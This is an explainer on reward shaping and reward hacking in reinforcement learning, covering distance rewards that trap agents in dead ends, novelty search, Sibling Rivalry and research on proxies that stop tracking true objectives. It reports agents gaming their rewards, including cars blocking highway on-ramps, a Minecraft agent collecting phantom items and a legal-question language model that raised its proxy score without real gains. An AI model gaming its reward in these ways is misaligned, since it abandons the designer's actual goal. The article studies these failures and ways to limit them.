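A designer may want to improve the potential while the agent learns. In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026), for example, a model that interprets images and text supplies the guidance, and the potential keeps changing throughout training. Early proofs of the theorem assumed that a state's potential stayed fixed. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, extended the result to changing potentials. If Φₖ is the potential in use at step k, the bonus becomes

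Fₖ = γΦₖ₊₁(s′) − Φₖ(s)

The program has to use the old version of the potential for the state the agent leaves and the new version for the state it enters. Suppose there is no discounting, and the potential is minus the distance on even-numbered steps and plus the distance on odd-numbered ones. If the program uses a single version for both states, an agent moving back and forth between distances 5 and 4 can gain 1 on every step. With the correct timing, the potential goes from −5 to 4 on the step forward and from 4 to −5 on the step back, so the rewards are 9 and −9 and cancel out.

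Bahrpeyma describes how this can go wrong in the many training programs that store past steps and learn from them again later. If the program updates the potential of the state the agent entered but keeps the old value for the state it left, the terms no longer cancel. Using the current potential function for both states restores the right form, although the agent then trains on a series of slightly different problems.

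When the potential depends on what the agent has learned, such as its current estimates of how good each state is, the theorem applies to a larger problem in which those estimates are part of the state. Bahrpeyma argues that this doesn't guarantee that the best policy for the original task stays the same. The vision-language method relies on Devlin and Kudenko's result to justify changing its potential, so whether the guarantee applies there depends on what information drives the changes.

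### Finding the best route in practice

Designers add bonuses to speed up learning, but the theorem does not guarantee that they will. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) warns that a bad potential can slow learning by any amount, for instance by steering exploration away from the useful parts of an environment.

A proof in Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* helps to explain this. Many simple agents keep a table of Q-values, which estimate the return that will follow each action in each state. Wiewiora compared an agent that receives potential-based bonuses with one that receives none but starts with the potential added to its Q-values. The two make the same updates throughout learning, and they behave identically under many common rules for choosing actions. The potential therefore works like an initial guess about how good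 each state is. Klassen explains that if the guess equals the best return available from each state, the optimal values that remain to be learned are all 0. If the guess is badly wrong, the agent has to unlearn it.

Müller and Kudenko (2025) found that how much a potential helps also depends on the agent's initial Q-values and the size of the task's own rewards. Adding a constant to the potential can improve learning even though it doesn't change how the potential ranks states. For a simulated humanoid robot, *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* reports only marginal gains in learning speed over ordinary shaping, but the potential-based bonuses were much less sensitive to their scale, which made them easier to tune.

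Some researchers give up the guarantee in the hope that their agents will learn faster. The guarantee holds for any potential, but it is hard to find one that helps. *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), which deals with agents that navigate websites, argues that exact potential-based shaping is rarely practical in complex environments because the true potentials are unknown, although the guarantee does not require them.

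The grid-world experiments show how much the result can depend on the task. Khabibullaev and Dandekar measured the area under the success curve, which is roughly the average success rate over the whole of training. These are their figures for the narrower field of view, with ten runs in each setting:

| Barrier | No shaping | Straight-line potential | Shortest-path potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lava | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.79 |
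| Wall | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.65 |

With lava, agents without shaping mostly failed because they could not find the gap, and the shortest-path potential led agents through it. Agents seldom needed shaping when the obstacle was a wall, and the straight-line potential slowed them by a small but statistically clear amount. The drop with the shortest-path potential was larger but not statistically clear, because it came from only three of the ten runs, in which the agent never learned. Agents in the other seven did well.

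In those three runs, the agents circled until time ran out. The researchers first suspected the small rewards that discounting creates, like the 0.5 per step for standing still in the corridor. In the failed runs, episodes that timed out had collected more total reward before discounting (2.51 to 2.77) than episodes that reached the goal (2.11 to 2.14). Discounting the whole episode would remove that advantage, but the training algorithm adjusts the policy using individual rewards and short stretches of an episode, and it rescales the rewards during training.

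To test the explanation, the researchers added a constant to the potential so that standing still gave the agent a small penalty instead of a reward. Two of ten new runs still failed to learn, compared with none of the ten without shaping. The cause remains unknown, but the researchers suggest that these runs may have failed because the agent's estimates of future reward now had to account for its position on the map, which it could not work out from the few squares it could see.

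## Why does rewarding closeness to the goal leave agents in dead ends?

Rewarding an agent for closeness to the goal can keep it from finding the best route, even when the reward doesn't change which route is best. Training improves a policy through small changes, so it can stop at a local optimum, a policy that every small change makes worse, even if a very different policy would do much better. These rewards tend to create local optima wherever a wall stands between the agent and the goal.

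### A goal two squares away

Suppose an agent starts at the closed east end of a corridor that runs along the southern edge of a map. The goal is two squares east of the agent, on the other side of the end wall. To reach it, the agent has to walk four squares west to the mouth of the corridor, one north, six east along the outside of the corridor and one south, a total of 12 steps.

Each step earns the agent the reduction in its straight-line distance to the goal, arrival earns another 10, and there is no discounting. The bonus is potential-based, so the best policy is still to walk to the goal. The detour returns 12, and staying put returns 0. But these are the distances along the way:

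| Steps taken | Straight-line distance | Steps still to go |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 12 |
| 1 | 3 | 11 |
| 4 | 6 | 8 |
| 5 | 6.1 | 7 |
| 9 | 2.2 | 3 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 2 |
| 12 | 0 | 0 |

At first the agent moves at random, and most attempts end inside the corridor. An attempt that ends back at the closed end returns 0, while one that ends at the mouth returns −4, so training makes moves to the west less likely. An attempt does better than staying put only once it gets ten steps along the detour. If the agent picks each direction a quarter of the time, its chance of making those ten moves in a row is about one in a million. Once training has cut the chance of a move west inside the corridor to one in ten, the chance of making all ten moves falls to about one in 41 million. The agent therefore becomes less likely to find the detour as it learns, and it ends up pushing against the end wall.

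As in the small maze, the goal is near in space but far in steps because coordinates ignore walls. *ScanDreamer* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a study of drone navigation, defines the detour ratio as the walking distance divided by the straight-line distance. The ratio is 6 in this example. The median was 1.29 in the study's test scenes that resembled its training scenes, so straight-line distance was usually a fair guide there. But 28 percent of the training scenes had a ratio above 2.

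*Language-Guided Hierarchical Locomotion for Small-Scale Bipedal Robots* (2026) describes the same failure in a walking robot whose maze required an S-shaped route. Rewarded for straight-line closeness to the goal, the robot walked towards it and pressed against the nearest wall. The researchers then placed ten waypoints along the known route and rewarded progress from each to the next. This works when someone already knows the solution, but the waypoints are specific to that maze. The trap is dependable enough that *Scalable Option Learning in High-Throughput Environments* (2025) uses it as a test, in a G-shaped maze where the agent must first move away from the goal and lose reward.

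### Walking distance and its cost

The obvious fix is to measure distance along paths the agent can walk, called geodesic distance. On a grid, a program can label the goal 0, every open square next to it 1, every unlabelled open square next to those 2, and so on. In the U-shaped example, every step of the detour then earns a reward of 1, and pushing against the end wall earns nothing.

In a 2026 drone study by Zhang and colleagues, drones trained with straight-line distance never succeeded at the highest speed tested, 9 metres per second, while those trained with shortest-path distance succeeded in 43.75 percent of attempts. Khabibullaev and Dandekar, whose shortest-path potential helped agents find the gap in a line of lava, cite this result but caution that most such studies did not use exact potential-based shaping. The distance measure may therefore not be the only cause of the failures,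 and the way the reward was given could also have mattered.

Walking distance requires a map. *Good Actions Succeed, Bad Actions Generalize* (2025) gives a common reward for indoor navigation, in which each step earns

dₜ₋₁ − dₜ − 0.0001

where dₜ is the walking distance after step t, and arrival earns another 2.5. The program that calculates the reward needs the true map during training, but the finished agent does not, since it no longer receives rewards. When the researchers removed the distance term, the agent failed completely. *Pushing the Limits of Reactive Planning* (2024) notes that walking distances are also expensive to compute for a whole environment. It uses them only in training, to teach a network to judge from its sensors which way the shortest path leads.

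Gao and colleagues calculate walking distance on a map that the drone builds from its own camera as it flies, so they don't need a true map. The program treats unseen areas as open. In the U-shaped example, the estimated distance would start at 2, the straight-line distance, and jump when the camera showed the end wall. The agent would lose reward on the step that revealed the wall, then gain reward for flying out. Entering and leaving a dead end therefore brings no net reward.

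Their agent reached the goal in 96.3 percent of 1,560 test episodes, compared with 59.6 percent for an earlier agent that had the same amount of training and a straight-line reward. The new agent also had a lasting memory of walls and a penalty for flying where its camera was not pointing, so the reward explains only part of the difference.

Even an accurate walking distance leaves out turning. *ADAPT* (2026) points out that it depends on the agent's position but not its heading. If each turn covers 30 degrees, an agent facing the opposite way needs six turns before it can walk towards the goal, and it earns no reward for them. *ADAPT* instead counts the remaining actions, including turns.

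Other researchers keep a simpler distance measure but change when progress is rewarded. In *GLST* (2026), a robot earns progress reward only when it gets closer to its current goal than it has been before. This removes the reward for repeatedly approaching the goal, and a separate penalty discourages the robot from returning to places it has visited. In the U-shaped example, walking west would no longer be penalized under the progress rule, but the first nine steps of the detour would earn no reward, so the agent would still have to find most of the route by chance.

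A system can also learn to estimate distance from images, so it doesn't need coordinates when it runs. *VLD* (2025) reports two ways this failed on long routes. Some agents explored until time ran out because no direction lowered the estimate clearly enough. Others stopped at a place that looked like the goal image but was far from the goal.

### Searching for new behaviour

Another approach ignores the distance to the goal. Lehman and Stanley tested it in *Abandoning Objectives* (2011), using simulated mazes with dead ends that led close to the goal. They trained robots by evolution, which repeatedly tests a population of neural networks and makes altered copies of those that score best. The robots could sense nearby walls and the rough direction of the goal.

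In one version, a network's score depended on how close to the goal the robot finished. In the other, called novelty search, it depended on how far the robot finished from the places where other robots had finished:

ρ(x) = (1/k) × [dist(x, μ₁) + … + dist(x, μₖ)]

Here x is the robot's final position, and μ₁ to μₖ are the k final positions nearest to x among the current population and an archive of earlier robots. Once many robots have finished in the same dead end, another robot that finishes there scores close to zero. A robot that comes back out and stops at the entrance scores more, even though it is farther from the goal. The program checked whether a robot had reached the goal, but only to determine when to stop.

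Lehman and Stanley ran each method 40 times on each of two maps, with up to 250,000 robot tests per run. As a control, they also gave networks random scores.

| Map | Novelty | Closeness | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |

On the medium map, rewarding closeness to the goal worked every time but needed about 56,000 tests on average, three times as many as rewarding novelty. On the hard map, which required robots to pass through areas much farther from the goal, it worked no better than giving random scores.

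Novelty search did well partly because outer walls enclosed the maze. A robot that kept finishing in new places would eventually run out of new places other than the goal. When Lehman and Stanley removed two walls from the hard map, robots could keep finishing at new points in the unlimited empty space outside without learning anything about the maze. Novelty search then succeeded in only 5 of 100 runs and rewarding closeness in 2, a difference too small to be statistically significant. The moving flowers in Pokémon Red likewise gave an agent endless novelty that had little to do with travel.

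A reward can combine novelty with closeness to the goal. In *Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Navigation by Reward Shaping*, Miranda, Neto and colleagues (2022) rewarded a robot at each step for the area it had newly mapped, divided by its distance to the goal. The robot stops earning this reward in a dead end once it has mapped it, and earns more for mapping new ground near the goal than far away. On three unfamiliar maps, their robots succeeded in 95, 83 and 59 percent of attempts, compared with 89, 62 and 36 percent for the best competing reward trained with the same algorithm. The rewards also differed in how they treated speed and obstacles, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the mapping term.

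### Attempts that repel each other

Trott, Zheng and colleagues (2019), in *Keeping Your Distance*, kept the straight-line distance and used the agent's failures to locate the dead ends. Their method, Sibling Rivalry, works with pairs of attempts.

1. The agent makes two attempts with the same policy, from the same start and towards the same goal.
2. Each attempt's end point becomes an "anti-goal" for the other. An attempt that reaches the goal scores 1. Any other attempt scores its distance from the anti-goal minus its distance from the goal, or 0 if that is lower.
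3. The program always learns from the attempt that ended farther from the goal. It learns from the closer one only if that attempt reached the goal, or if the two ended within a set distance, ε, of each other.

In the U-shaped example, suppose the closer attempt ends at the closed end of the corridor and the other ends at the mouth. The second attempt is 6 from the goal and 4 from its anti-goal, so it scores −2. The score would be −2 anywhere else in the corridor, because each step west adds 1 to both distances, so walking out of the dead end no longer lowers the score. Once the agent turns the corner, its score improves with every step, from −1.96 at the corner to −1.24 on the square just across the side wall from the start, and 0 one square farther on.

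The attempt that stayed in the dead end is 2 from the goal and 4 from its own anti-goal, so it scores 0, the highest score possible without reaching the goal. Learning from this attempt would pull the policy back towards the end wall, so the third step usually leaves out the closer attempt. When both attempts reach the goal, each scores 1, as it would under a plain reward for arrival.

Trott and colleagues ran each method five times in a ten-by-ten maze where the agent knew its own coordinates and the goal's but could not see the walls. Agents given a plain distance reward always settled in a corridor at the top and never reached the goal, while those trained with Sibling Rivalry reached it in all five runs. Hindsight experience replay, which learns from a failed attempt by treating the place the agent reached as the intended goal, succeeded in one run. In a U-shaped maze with a simulated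 four-legged robot, Sibling Rivalry again succeeded every time. Agents using hindsight replay found the goal in three of five runs but did not learn to reach it reliably, and agents given a curiosity bonus found it in two.

Distance rewards also failed when no wall blocked the agent. In one task, the agent had to turn grid squares on or off to copy a pattern, and its distance from the goal was the number of wrong squares. An untrained agent that switched a square at random usually made the pattern worse, so agents soon learned never to switch any. Similarly, agents given a plain distance reward in a Minecraft building task stopped placing blocks within about 1,000 episodes. Sibling Rivalry overcame both problems.

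A NeurIPS reviewer of *Keeping Your Distance* (2019) asked how the method could work in a long, straight corridor. If the end point of the more successful attempt repels the other attempt, the agent might turn back towards the start. The reviewer argued that if the distance reward is strong enough to prevent that, the method should fail when two long corridors form a U.

Trott and colleagues responded by testing both layouts at several lengths. Agents solved the straight corridor quickly at every length. They also solved the U, but success depended heavily on ε in the longest versions, where almost every point was farther from the goal than the dead end. If ε was too small, agents in the ten-by-ten maze explored without making much progress, and if it was too large, they settled in the usual dead end. The range of ε that works narrows as straight-line distance becomes more misleading, so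 the method needs the most careful tuning in the mazes where it is most useful.

The reviewer raised the paper's rating from 5 to 6 but still did not fully understand why the method worked in the U. The scoring rule suggests why it works in the straight corridor. An attempt that stops behind its sibling gets the same score wherever it stops, so turning back does not improve its score. If the two attempts end 10 and 11 squares from the goal, the closer one scores −9 and the other −10. If ε is at least 1, the program learns from both, which favours moving forward.

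The same reviewer asked for a comparison with a simple bonus for the number of map regions visited in an episode. Agents given that bonus found the goal slightly sooner but solved the mazes less consistently, because the bonus rewarded covering ground rather than reaching the goal. The reviewer also noted that some games generate a new map for every episode, which makes it hard to get matched pairs of attempts. Trott and colleagues showed that the two attempts can start from different points, but both attempts in their test used the same maze.

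### Wandering in ambiguous corridors

Rewarding progress in walking distance removes the dead end behind the U-shaped wall, but agents trained this way can still wander. In image-goal navigation, an agent receives a picture taken at the goal and has to find that place in an unfamiliar building with a camera but no map. *Think before Go* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) starts with a reward for reducing the walking distance, minus 0.01 per action, plus 5 for getting within a metre of the goal and another 5 for also facing the right way. When the agent took a wrong turn or explored an ambiguous corridor, it could end up turning left and right or doubling back.

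The reward comes from the true map, but the agent must choose actions from what it sees. If two corridors look alike but the goal lies in opposite directions, the agent needs to move in opposite directions in response to the same view. The distance term also does little to discourage wandering, because the agent regains the reward it lost by walking away when it returns. The only remaining loss is the penalty for each action, which adds up to 1 over a hundred wasted actions.

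Li and colleagues added a model that interprets images and text and gives the agent a short instruction every 15 steps, such as to walk down the hallway. They also added a penalty for path length and for returning to places the agent had already visited. With their chosen weight of 0.2, walking a metre down the wrong corridor and back incurs a penalty of 0.4 for the distance alone.

The instructions raised the success rate from 92.5 to 93.4 percent, and the path-weighted score, which also takes account of the length of the route, from 63.5 to 66.2 percent. Li and colleagues then tested the penalties on agents that already had the instructions, in buildings the agents had not seen in training:

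| Penalty | Success rate | Path-weighted score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.4% | 66.2% |
| Revisits only | 91.6% | 70.6% |
| Path length only | 91.4% | 68.1% |
| Both | 94.0% | 71.2% |

The penalties mainly shortened the routes. Either one alone made agents slightly less likely to reach the goal, and the small gain in success from using both depended on the weight. With a weight of 0.1 or 0.3 instead of 0.2, the success rate fell to 91.9 or 90.6 percent, which is lower than with no penalty, though the routes were still more efficient. With a weight of 1, it fell to 71.8 percent. An agent in a dead end has to retrace its steps to get out, and a strong penalty discourages this as much as it discourages aimless wandering.

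Li and colleagues also had to delay the penalty. Early in training, an agent rarely reaches the goal, so if every movement is penalised, standing still can look like the best choice, which creates another local optimum. They trained the agent on the original reward until it made steady progress towards goals, and only then added the penalty. About 10 million more training steps were enough to reduce the wandering noticeably.

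## Why can more training on the reward lower navigation success?

An agent can fail because it settles in a dead end without finding the policy with the highest reward. It can also fail after finding that policy, if the reward is a proxy and the policy that maximizes it never reaches the goal. In that case, the agent may reach the goal more often early in training and less often later, while its reward keeps rising.

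### Twelve routes

Suppose an agent chooses among twelve routes through a building. Ten wander and earn no proxy reward, one leads to the goal and earns 0.8, and one circles past some bonus points and earns 1. The agent picks each route with a probability proportional to exp(β × proxy reward), where β is the optimisation pressure, meaning how hard training pushes the policy towards the highest proxy reward. At β = 0, the agent is equally likely to pick any route.

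| β | Average proxy reward | Chance of wandering | Chance of reaching the goal | Chance of looping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.15 | 0.833 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| 4 | 0.83 | 0.112 | 0.275 | 0.613 |
| 10 | 0.98 | under 0.001 | 0.119 | 0.880 |
| 20 | 1.00 | under 0.001 | 0.018 | 0.982 |

The proxy reward rises with β throughout the table. The chance of reaching the goal more than triples to a peak of 0.277 when β is about 3.7, then drops below its starting value. When β is low, probability shifts from the ten wandering routes to both the goal route and the loop. By β = 10 the agent almost never wanders, so the loop can become more likely only if the goal route becomes less likely.

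With a thousand wandering routes instead of ten, the peak would come at a β of about 8.3. A designer with a large maze might therefore see success improve for a long time before it started to fall. If the loop earned 0.7 instead of 1, success would keep rising towards 1, reaching 0.73 at β = 10 and 0.88 at β = 20.

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) names some of these outcomes. In the strong case, the goal's expected value falls to its minimum as selection on the proxy gets stronger, as it does with the twelve routes. In the weak case, it stays below some level that is less than its maximum. This would happen if the loop and the goal route both earned 1, because success would level off at one half. Goodhart's law does not apply when the goal's value rises to its maximum, as with the loop that earns 0.7. For proxies that can take a continuous range of values, *Take Goodhart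 Seriously* (2025) explains that the outcome under strong pressure depends critically on the tail of the discrepancy between proxy and goal (roughly, how often the two differ by a very large amount).

### Where the path bends

The twelve routes show that success can rise and then fall, but an agent in a maze makes many small choices instead of picking a whole route. Karwowski and colleagues explain the same pattern for such agents with geometry. They describe each policy by its occupancy measure, which lists how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less:

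η(s, a) = P(s₀ = s, a₀ = a) + γP(s₁ = s, a₁ = a) + γ²P(s₂ = s, a₂ = a) + …

A policy's expected return is the sum of the entries in its occupancy measure, each multiplied by the reward for that state and action. The return is therefore a linear function of the occupancy measure, whatever the reward is.

Each policy is then a point in a space with one dimension for every pair of state and action. The achievable points fill a polytope, a solid with flat faces, usually in far more than three dimensions. Its corners are policies that always take the same action in the same state, and its faces are limits that no policy can cross, such as the fact that how often an agent takes an action cannot be negative.

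A reward corresponds to the direction in this space in which return rises fastest. Karwowski and colleagues measure how far a proxy is from the true objective by the angle between their two directions, after removing any part that no change of policy could affect. If the angle is 0, all policies rank in the same order under both rewards. This step completely removes the potential-based bonuses of Ng and colleagues, so adding such a bonus to a reward does not change its angle to any other reward.

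Suppose training follows steepest ascent, always moving the policy in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. If the angle between the two rewards is less than 90 degrees and the policy starts inside the polytope, training at first also improves the true objective. Eventually the path reaches a face of the polytope and must turn to follow it. The new direction still raises the proxy but may lower the true objective.

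The bend is easy to calculate for the twelve routes, where a policy is a list of twelve probabilities. The angle between the proxy and success at reaching the goal is about 55 degrees. Starting from equal probabilities, steepest ascent on the proxy lowers the probabilities of all ten wandering routes at the same rate and raises those of the goal route and the loop. The ten reach zero together, when the goal route is at 0.44 and the loop at 0.56. From there, the only way to raise the proxy is to move probability from the goal route to the loop, so success falls from 0.44 to 0. The exponential rule in the table follows a smoother path, so success peaks lower.

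A bend in the path does not always lower success. A fall is less likely if the angle between the two rewards is small, and the path may turn many times before success falls. But Karwowski and colleagues prove that the proxy gain per unit of distance never increases along the path. In the example, the gain after the bend is only 12 percent of the gain before it. When the gain is this small, the path is moving almost at right angles to the proxy's direction, so even a true objective that points in nearly the same direction as the proxy could be getting worse. The risk therefore grows with optimisation pressure.

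### How often success falls

Karwowski and colleagues generated many small environments to estimate how common the pattern is. These included square grids with sides of 2 to 14 squares, grids with a cliff along one edge, branching trees, and environments with random connections between up to 512 states. The discount factor ranged from 0.5 to 0.99. In each environment, they drew two random rewards, treated one as the true objective, and made ten proxies by blending the two in different proportions.

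In 19.3 percent of the 30,400 results reported by Karwowski and colleagues, the true return rose and then fell as optimisation pressure increased. They describe the effect as common but not universal.

The figure depends on how the researchers generated the proxy rewards. They mixed the true objective with a random reward, which is not how a human designer makes a proxy, and a designer's proxy might do better or worse. The count also includes drops of any size. The researchers scaled returns from 0 to 1, measured the drop from the best true return to the return at full optimization pressure, and found that small drops were much more common than large ones.

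The agents in this experiment also did not learn by trial and error. The researchers computed each policy directly from the environment's rules and varied the pressure with one of two formulas. One formula has the same form as the rule for the twelve routes, but applies to single actions. The researchers expect most training methods to follow a path roughly like steepest ascent, but a neural network that learns from a screen image could follow a very different one.

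Further experiments varied one property of the environment at a time. Proxies at a wider angle to the true objective led to larger drops, with a correlation of 0.29, and the peak tended to come earlier. Drops were slightly larger when the discount factor was closer to 1, as it usually has to be when goals are far away, but the correlation was only 0.07. The number of states made no significant difference, so these results are no evidence that a larger maze by itself makes the problem worse or better.

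### Proxies that can never mislead

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) work out when a designer can find a proxy for which success cannot fall. They call a proxy hackable if it ranks any two policies in the opposite order to the true objective. If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable, and improving the proxy return can never lower the true return.

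"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" proves that if an agent can use any policy, including ones that act partly at random, only two kinds of proxy are unhackable, meaning that switching to a policy with a higher proxy return never lowers the true return. One kind ranks all policies exactly as the true objective does. The other gives every policy the same return, which makes it useless for training.

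An example with three policies shows why the condition is demanding. Suppose a direct route is worth 1 to the designer, a slow route 0.5 and getting lost 0, and the proxy scores them 1, 0.8 and 0, which is the right order. An agent could take the direct route 60 percent of the time and get lost the other 40 percent. This mixture is worth 0.6 to the designer, more than the slow route's 0.5, but its proxy score is 0.6, less than the slow route's 0.8. Only a score of exactly 0.5 for the slow route avoids every such conflict. The proxy therefore has to match the relative distances between the policies' values as well as their order.

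Skalse and colleagues prove that the same result holds even if we consider only policies that score close to the best on the proxy, or only policies that are nearly free of randomness. With a finite list of policies, however, there is always a useful proxy that differs from the true objective but is still unhackable.

The paper's example is a robot that decides which of three rooms to clean. If every room is worth 1, a proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is safe. A proxy that counts only the attic is unsafe because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen. A proxy that ignores differences in value can also be safe or unsafe. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, counting clean rooms is safe. If the last room is worth 3 instead, counting is unsafe because it ranks cleaning the other two rooms, worth 2.5 together, above cleaning the last one.

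Skalse and colleagues call their own definition "arguably too strict". It counts a proxy as hackable even if training would never find the policies it misranks. It also treats both directions of error alike, although a policy that does well on the true objective and badly on the proxy is seldom a danger, because training on the proxy is unlikely to produce it. A hackable proxy does not always lead to hacking. Almost all of the blended proxies in Karwowski and colleagues' experiment must have been hackable under this definition, but most of them caused no fall in true return. The theorem rules out a general guarantee for imperfect proxies, but it does not establish how much harm a particular proxy will do.

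### When ability makes things worse

The effect of optimisation pressure also depends on what the agent can do. Suppose circling past the bonus points takes precise steering that a beginner lacks. The beginner then has only eleven of the twelve routes to choose from, and at β = 4 it reaches the goal 71 percent of the time. At the same pressure, a more skilled agent with all twelve routes earns more proxy reward but reaches the goal 28 percent of the time.

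Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt looked for this effect in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022). They built four environments with flawed rewards and varied the agents' abilities by changing the neural network's size, how finely the agent could control its actions, the noise in its observations and the length of training. More capable agents often earned more proxy reward but less true reward. According to Skalse and colleagues, optimising the proxy led to reward hacking in five of the nine settings tested, and in some cases the true reward at first rose with the proxy, then suddenly collapsed.

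*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) describes a simulated highway on which a few self-driving cars travelled among human drivers. The true objective was to keep everyone's total travel time low, but the cars were optimised for a proxy, average speed. They blocked the on-ramps, which let traffic already on the highway move freely and raised the average speed, while drivers stuck on the ramps never reached their destinations.

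Like the 19.3 percent, the five out of nine is not a general failure rate, because Pan and colleagues wrote the proxies by hand to study reward hacking. But the effect of ability also appears when nobody is trying to produce it. For instance, the agents that hallucinated the Oracle in NetHack relied on survival skills that earlier agents lacked.

An agent can also stop using a loophole as it becomes more skilled. In *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (2022), researchers at OpenAI trained a neural network to imitate people playing Minecraft in online videos. They then used reinforcement learning to teach it to make a diamond pickaxe, with a reward for each item needed. These rewards could be far apart, as human players often take more than 10,000 actions to find a diamond after making an iron pickaxe. A reward could also encourage a bad strategy. The fastest way to collect cobblestone was to dig straight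 down and leave the crafting table behind, but the agent would need the table to make its next tool. The main training run took about six days and 1.4 million episodes.

Dharna and colleagues describe a loophole in this reward. If a player clicks on an item in the recipe book and closes the inventory at the right moment, the item appears in the inventory without the player having made it. The player cannot use this phantom item, but the reward program counted it. An agent that began from the general imitation model learned this trick and collected the reward for a crafting table. It had no real table, so it could not make even a wooden pickaxe.

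A second agent started from a model with extra training on the first few minutes of human games, when players repeatedly make tables and simple tools. This agent avoided the trap. According to the researchers, this was because it already crafted items properly often enough to earn the later rewards, which phantom items would have blocked.

A simple calculation shows how skill could tip the balance. Suppose the loophole brings 1 point for certain and then nothing more, while an honest agent completes each item in a long series with probability p and stops at its first failure. With a point for each item, its expected total is

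p + p² + p³ + … = p / (1 − p)

The honest agent's expected score is 0.67 points at p = 0.4, which is less than the loophole gives, and 1.5 points at p = 0.6. The loophole gives a higher expected score only when p is below 0.5.

Dharna and colleagues infer that a model will abandon the loophole once it can earn the later rewards often enough. The evidence is indirect because it comes from comparing two agents with different starting points, and the skilled agent avoided the loophole rather than learning it and then giving it up. Still, the case fits the findings of Pan and colleagues. In their highway task, blocking the ramps earned the highest proxy reward they found, so better optimisation led towards it. In Minecraft, crafting as intended earned more in the long run, so only an agent that could not yet do this well enough used the loophole.

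### Stopping before the fall

If success will fall after some point in training, the designer can stop before then, but must find that point without measuring the true objective. Karwowski and colleagues give a rule that needs only an upper limit, θ, on the angle between the proxy and the true objective. At each stage of training, the designer calculates how much proxy return the policy gains per unit of distance it moves in the space of occupancy measures. The designer stops training when this gain drops below sin θ times the greatest gain possible in any direction.

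Up to this point, training provably cannot have lowered performance on any true objective within the angle θ of the proxy. For training methods whose gains shrink steadily, such as steepest ascent, the rule also picks the stopping point with the best worst-case performance.

For the twelve routes, a limit of 55 degrees gives a sin θ of about 0.82. The gain drops from its maximum before the bend to 12 percent of that maximum after it, so training stops exactly at the bend, with a success rate of 0.44. The rule would let training continue only if the designer knew that the angle was less than about 7 degrees.

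Stopping training early can also prevent the agent from fully learning what the designer wants. Suppose the building needs a patrol, and the designer wants the agent to walk the loop. The angle between the proxy and this objective is about 41 degrees, so training stops at the same bend. The agent then walks the loop 56 percent of the time, when further training would have raised this to 100 percent. The rule cannot distinguish the two designers because it uses only the proxy and the angle.

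Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in the environments from their earlier experiment. It prevented the fall in every case, but the agents lost between 10 and 44 percent of their true reward on average, depending on the type of environment:

| Environment | Average true reward lost |
|---|---|
| Grid with a cliff | 44% |
| Grid with a rewarded path | 41% |
| Grid with rewards at two corners | 29–31% |
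| Tree | 20–21% |
| Random connections | 10% |

Average losses were highest in the environments most like a navigation task, but individual runs varied widely. In environments with random connections, half of the runs lost almost nothing, and in every type of environment some agents earned more true reward than full training would have given them. The loss also tended to be smaller when the proxy was close to the true objective. Because the average loss is so high, the researchers recommend the method mainly for cases where avoiding a fall in true reward is essential.

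A designer also has to know the angle θ. If the chosen limit is smaller than the real angle, success can fall as far as it would have with no stopping rule. A designer who can occasionally check the true objective, for example by asking an expert to judge some episodes, can estimate the angle. In a large environment, the program also has to estimate the occupancy measure from sample episodes, which is slow and imprecise.

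Stopping early also can't improve an agent whose success never rises, though it saves computing time. *Better Call Reward* (2026) studied a language model that answers legal questions. The model's proxy reward rose from −0.5 to 1.7 over about 15,000 reward calculations, while its true reward stayed near zero. In the second half of training, the proxy reward averaged 1.02 and the true reward averaged 0.03.

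### Staying close to a known policy

Designers can also limit optimisation by letting training continue but penalising the agent for straying too far from a policy they already trust to some extent. Laidlaw and colleagues base both a definition of reward hacking and a remedy on this idea. In their account, a designer usually has some ordinary behaviour in mind, such as human driving, and picks a measure that correlates with the true objective under that behaviour. For example, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short journey times as long as people drive normally.

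The base policy is the agent's ordinary behaviour. A proxy is correlated if it has a positive correlation, r, with the true reward across the states and actions that the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. This definition excludes measures that were never plausible and sets a clear threshold for failure.

Suppose the base policy chooses among the twelve routes at random, with a success rate of 0.083. The correlation between the proxy and success is then 0.58, so the proxy qualifies. At β = 10, the success rate is 0.119, less than half its peak, but this does not count as reward hacking because the rate is still above the base policy's. It counts only once β passes 12. The definition is therefore more lenient than the one by Skalse and colleagues, under which the proxy was hackable from the start.

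In the highway example, human drivers almost never stop on a ramp indefinitely, so their behaviour doesn't reveal that average speed would be a poor measure there. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a similar failure in language models. Early in training, outputs with a high proxy reward also tend to be of high quality, but further optimisation leads to unfamiliar kinds of output whose scores depend mostly on superficial features.

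Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower limit on how much the true reward must improve:

gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) × [gain in proxy reward − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

Each gain is measured relative to the base policy, in units of the standard deviation of that reward under the base policy. χ² is the chi-squared divergence, which measures how different the two policies' visits are. Each state and action has a ratio, which is how often the new policy goes there divided by how often the base policy does. The divergence is the average of this ratio over the new policy's visits, minus 1. It is 0 if the policies behave alike, and very large if the new policy spends its time in places the base policy rarely goes.

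If the agent always loops, χ² is 11, the proxy gain is 2.52 and the penalty is 2.70. The right-hand side is negative, so the formula guarantees no improvement, and the success rate falls to zero. The policy with the best guarantee takes the goal route 43 percent of the time and the loop 57 percent. Its proxy gain is 2.26 and its penalty is 1.84, which guarantees a success rate of at least 0.28. Its actual success rate is 0.43.

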